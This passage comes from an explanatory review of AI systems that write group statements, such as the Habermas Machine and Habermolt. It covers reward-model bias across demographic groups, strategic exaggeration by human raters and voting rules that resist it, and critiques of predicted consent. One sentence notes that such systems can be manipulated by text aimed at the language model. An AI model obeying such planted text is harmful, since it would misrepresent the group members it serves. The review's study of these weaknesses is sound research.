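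Voting works well in this calculation because the members' judgements do not share the reward model's errors. Members have to read four statements rather than one, which takes little effort compared with writing an opinion. People do not always give the same rating twice, so real votes are noisier than the calculation assumes, and the true gain would be smaller.

Voters cannot correct an error that affects the whole shortlist. If the reward model overrates long statements, all four shortlisted statements may be long. Adding a randomly chosen candidate would help reveal such errors, as it would have in Bakker and colleagues' second round of training data.

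## Unequal errors between people and deliberate misreporting

A reward model can be accurate on average and still misjudge one member of a group far more often than the others. Suppose it orders pairs of candidate statements correctly 75% of the time for four members and 60% of the time for the fifth, the members' tastes are unrelated, and the system picks the statement with the highest mean score out of sixteen. The fifth member's scores lie closer together, as they do for members who write vague opinions, so they have less effect on the choice. On average, the chosen statement will suit each of the first four members 0.61 standard deviations better than a random candidate would, but the fifth only 0.12 better.

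Giving every member's scores the same spread, roughly as an election gives each member one ballot, changes these figures to 0.56 and 0.24. The fifth member now has as much say as the others, but their predicted ballot often ranks the wrong statement first. Real people's tastes overlap, so a poorly predicted member usually gains something from a statement chosen to suit everyone else, though a lone dissenter may gain nothing.

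### Whose approval is harder to predict

A reward model learns from the people in its training data which statements people will accept. For both DeepMind systems, those people were UK residents. Someone who writes that healthcare should stay as it is will accept different compromises in Britain than in the United States, and a model trained only on British ratings cannot learn the difference. Although the Habermas Machine did equally well with a representative UK sample, Tessler and colleagues call for separate tests on subgroups, since a system can do well overall but poorly for a small group.

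Written opinions create a second inequality. Bakker and colleagues accepted opinions as short as ten words, such as "No, because people should decide for themselves what to do". People with very different ideas of an acceptable compromise could write that sentence. Tessler and colleagues warn that the model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or write in non-standard English, and that the result may favour more articulate members. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language in reward models, adds that little is known about who supplied the ratings in most reward datasets, so people who suspect that a model misreads them often can't check whether anyone like them helped to train it.

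Consistency filters can remove people whose judgements differ from the rest, as well as careless raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harm. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found that the inconsistency was systematic and shifted ratings in one direction. Removing raters who only added random noise should have moved the averages much less, and in no particular direction.

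They think many inconsistent answers express no real preference, and that developers should exclude these or give them less weight. They would keep answers that reflect weakly held preferences, which are also inconsistent, but interpret them with caution. A single cut-off like Bakker and colleagues' does not separate the two cases. The people it removes will still join groups, and the model will have no examples of their judgments.

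### Measured gaps between groups

Several studies have found that models predict some kinds of people better than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) returns to the study of Brazilian voters and reports that predictions were systematically more accurate for younger, liberal and college-educated participants. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations of particular people, built from extensive data about each one. The researchers trained a second model to predict each simulation's accuracy from the person's characteristics. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

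Moderates were also the easiest to predict in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), which predicted the average answers of demographic groups to a large political survey. Errors grew towards both ends of the political spectrum but were similar for men and women. One possible reason is that moderates' answers lie near the overall average, which a model can guess while knowing little about moderates. This matters for the group method because reactions to a compromise are most uncertain among members with strong opposing views.

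*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven pooled reward models. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a set of survey questions, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. The comparison covered 60 demographic groups and 493 questions from American opinion polls, along with data from PRISM. Overall similarity to people's answers depended mostly on the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

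The seven models largely matched the same groups best, however. The average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, and it was much higher for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for ethnic groups (0.30). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and they matched groups with more extreme political views less well. The result for education is the opposite of the result for simulated people, so a developer cannot assume that a new model will favour the same groups as an old one. Elle also found no evidence that prompting a model towards a group's perspective overcomes these biases. Unlike a personalized reward model, those models had not learned to use information about a person.

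A model's scores can also depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had a reward model score the same answer to two versions of a request that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher when the request mentioned a white or male person. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports significant differences in average score between most pairs of groups in every reward model it tested, though the gaps were smaller in two of the best models. A bonus that raises all of a member's scores equally acts like the arbitrary constants left by pairwise training, so it would distort the result of the minimum rule but not of an election.

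The main evidence against unequal errors comes from *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalized reward model that sorts PRISM's users by similar preferences into a few large groups and many small ones. Accuracy was 65.32% averaged over all samples and 65.21% when every group counted equally. The second figure would have been clearly lower if the model had been much more accurate for large groups than for small ones. The two figures could still agree if accuracy varied widely among groups of the same size. The paper's clustering may also place a person with rare tastes in the nearest common group.

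Only the Brazilian study and *P-GenRM* measured how well a model predicts people's choices between texts, and neither used group statements. Researchers could fill part of this gap by using the published Habermas Machine data to calculate pairwise accuracy separately for group members in the majority and in the minority on each question, which would require no demographic information.

### Statements that miss the majority's position

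Gudiño-Rosero reports that 56% of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match the majority's position, according to an automatic classifier. If the system served minorities badly, its statements might be expected to side with majorities, which is close to the reverse of this result. Gudiño-Rosero measured the figure as a baseline for a study of manipulation, to find how often statements matched the majority when nobody was interfering.

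The classifier labels each text as agreeing with a proposal, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. Gudiño-Rosero applied it to questions that begin with "Should". A label is the majority position if more than half of the group's opinions have it. "Agree" is also the majority position if exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, and the same rule applies to "disagree". In almost all other cases the majority position is ambiguous, such as when the group is evenly split or has two supporters, one opponent and two unclear opinions. The group statement matches if it gets the same label as the majority.

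The 56% miss rate looks very poor, since picking one of the three labels at random would miss two thirds of the time, but the classifier may not suit group statements. Gudiño-Rosero trained it to copy GPT-4o's labels on individual opinions, and it matched those labels on 98% of 600 opinions not used in training. It was not tested this way on group statements, which often acknowledge both sides before reaching a qualified conclusion.

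The reward model's errors are also unlikely to explain most of the mismatch. Three general language models that wrote statements directly, with no predicted approval or election, missed the majority's position 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Either language models tend to blur the majority's position when they write for a group, or the classifier treats balanced writing as ambiguous.

Tessler and colleagues present evidence that their statements reflect minority opinions in proportion to their share of the group, and more than that after critiques. This is compatible with a high mismatch rate. If a group has three supporters at +1 and two opponents at −1, a statement that weighs everyone equally lies at 0.2, only slightly on the supporters' side. A reader could fairly call it ambiguous, but the correct answer under the majority test is "agree", so a system that weighs minorities in proportion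 would often fail.

Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the statement. A group that wants to know which side won needs the majority's position, while one that wants a text most members can sign may prefer the 0.2. The 56% figure counts both softened versions of the majority's view and statements that take the minority's side, and only the second would be a clear failure for both kinds of group. People could settle the matter by sorting a sample of the mismatched statements into these two types.

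### The incentive to exaggerate

The method also assumes that people describe their views honestly. If the system averages scores, a member can gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example of five members and three candidates, A had the highest mean, at 5.2, and B had 4.8. The fifth member scored A, B and C at 2, 4 and 2. Suppose this member writes a furious paragraph that exaggerates these preferences and leads the reward model to predict 1, 7 and 1. B's mean rises to 5.4, A's falls to 5.0, and B becomes the group's statement.

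An election removes this incentive, because exaggerating does not change the member's ranking. Tessler and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring rankings to averaged scores. Members can still misreport their rankings, for example by placing the strongest rival to their favourite last. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that every ordinary voting rule for three or more candidates is sometimes open to this kind of misreporting, unless it simply follows one voter. Someone who writes a paragraph for a reward model would find it hard to work out which lie would help, but Tessler and colleagues expect that some people may learn to manipulate the system after using it repeatedly. Members who vote on the final four statements can misreport their preferences directly.

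Park and colleagues show how much one person can gain by exaggerating under a rule that protects the least satisfied. Each rater divides 100% between two answers according to how much they like them. One rater gives the first answer 60% and the second 40%, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest share each answer receives, 20% and 40%, and rescales these to add up to 100%, which gives 33% and 67%. If the first rater instead reports about 87% and 13%, the lowest shares become 20% and 13%, and the group's result becomes 60% and 40%, the same as that rater's true opinion.

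They remedy this by charging each person for the effect of that person's report on everyone else. The rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each person then pays the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance from the result, compared with the result the rule would have picked without it.

In an example with three people, distance is the squared gap between a person's true score and the group result. Two people give an answer 0.2 and the third gives it 0.8, so the result is the average, 0.4. The third person's own distance is 0.4², or 0.16. Without the third person, the result would have been 0.2, so the charge for the distance added for the other two is 2 × 0.2², or 0.08, and the third person's total loss is 0.24. If the third person reported 1.0 instead, the result would be 0.47 and their own distance would fall to 0.11, but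 the charge would rise to 0.14. The total loss would be 0.25, slightly more than for an honest report.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. Someone must be able to impose the charges, and Park and colleagues suggest a government tax or lower payments from an AI company to its raters. People must care only about the charge and how far the result is from their true opinion. They must also express their opinions as probabilities over a fixed list of answers, whereas Habermas Machine participants write paragraphs before any candidates exist. The charges would also be awkward in a democratic setting. In the example, the two people who agree each pay 0.02 for an honest report, while the honest dissenter pays 0.08.

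Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a method that doesn't use payments. They prove that one dishonest rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that, with k raters, a method completely safe from misreporting can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or a fifth with five raters.

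Their compromise is to take the median of the raters' estimated preferences, feature by feature, while allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five people care about cost with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last person reports 20, the mean rises to 6 but the median stays at 3. Taking the median makes honest reporting approximately each rater's best strategy, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The method requires, among other things, that the system can vary each feature of its answers independently. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly the last person feels, even when the 10 is honest.

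Both proposals concern the people whose judgements train a model. Raters in the DeepMind studies had little reason to lie, since each was one of more than a thousand and had no stake in later groups' decisions. A member of a group making a real decision has much more influence and much more to gain. Systems that write group statements have also been shown to be vulnerable to text written to manipulate the language model rather than to express an opinion.

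### Whether predicted approval can stand in for consent

Some critics object to using predictions at all, even if everyone is honest and the predictions are accurate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers how much each person likes each statement, while other tools ask them. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design reflects a very narrow idea of deliberative democracy, which sometimes overvalues agreement, limits people to private contributions, and reduces their role to producing and evaluating opinions. On this view, people have not deliberated unless they have argued with one another, even if they like the result.

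*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises related objections. One critic, Volpe, argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The critics broadly agree that endorsing a statement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace and challenge how it represents them.

Tessler and colleagues intend the system's statements as proposals that people can revise and must finally approve or reject, not as binding policy. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had affected the outcome and almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view. Tessler and colleagues also suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a clarifying question when the model's prediction for someone is uncertain.

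This answers the objection that the machine decides for people, at least while the final vote remains. It does not answer Palomo Hernández's objection, because the article considers voting and writing critiques too narrow as forms of participation. The surveys come from research sessions with no political stakes, and Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would trust the process in a real political dispute. The vote also comes too late to help a member whom the model misread if they find none of the four shortlisted statements acceptable.

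Newer designs remove people from the ranking itself. Habermolt, a public website run by Low and colleagues, gives each user a personal AI agent. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion for the user, can propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze rule. When a new proposal arrives, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider it.

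Users can edit the notes, the opinion, the ranking and any statement their agent has proposed. A weekly email shows each user the action that a language model judges most likely to have misrepresented them. In principle this gives people more control than the Habermas Machine, where they cannot see or change their predicted rankings. But of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never checked.

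Results from Low and colleagues suggest that the language model's usual answer was replacing some of what the agents knew about their users. They measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means almost identical content. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, and those written after the user was interviewed on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own opened with the phrase "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the users who were interviewed may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

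This makes agreement between agents hard to interpret. When Low and colleagues compared ten methods, two language models judged Habermolt's procedure the best at representing the agents. But if the agents' opinions come partly from their language model, their consensus does too. The procedure's statements also tended to be vague. The two judges rated how ready the statements were to put into practice at 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a single request that asked for specifics.

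When a user makes a correction, the platform cannot distinguish a fix to an agent's mistake from a change of mind. Correcting the notes affects only future discussions, so users must find and fix earlier misrepresentations themselves, which takes more work the more active their agent has been.

Zaghouani proposes stronger rights for participants. Anyone could challenge a clause that misrepresents them up to three times per round, or more if their views have little support in the group. The system would test which contributions shaped a clause by removing them and generating the clause again. People would then ratify or veto the final text. Nobody has yet tested the whole design with a real group. People could use the right to challenge a clause as little as they used Habermolt's editing tools. A compulsory vote on the final text would not depend on people choosing to check, but it would take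 up some of the time that personal agents are meant to save.
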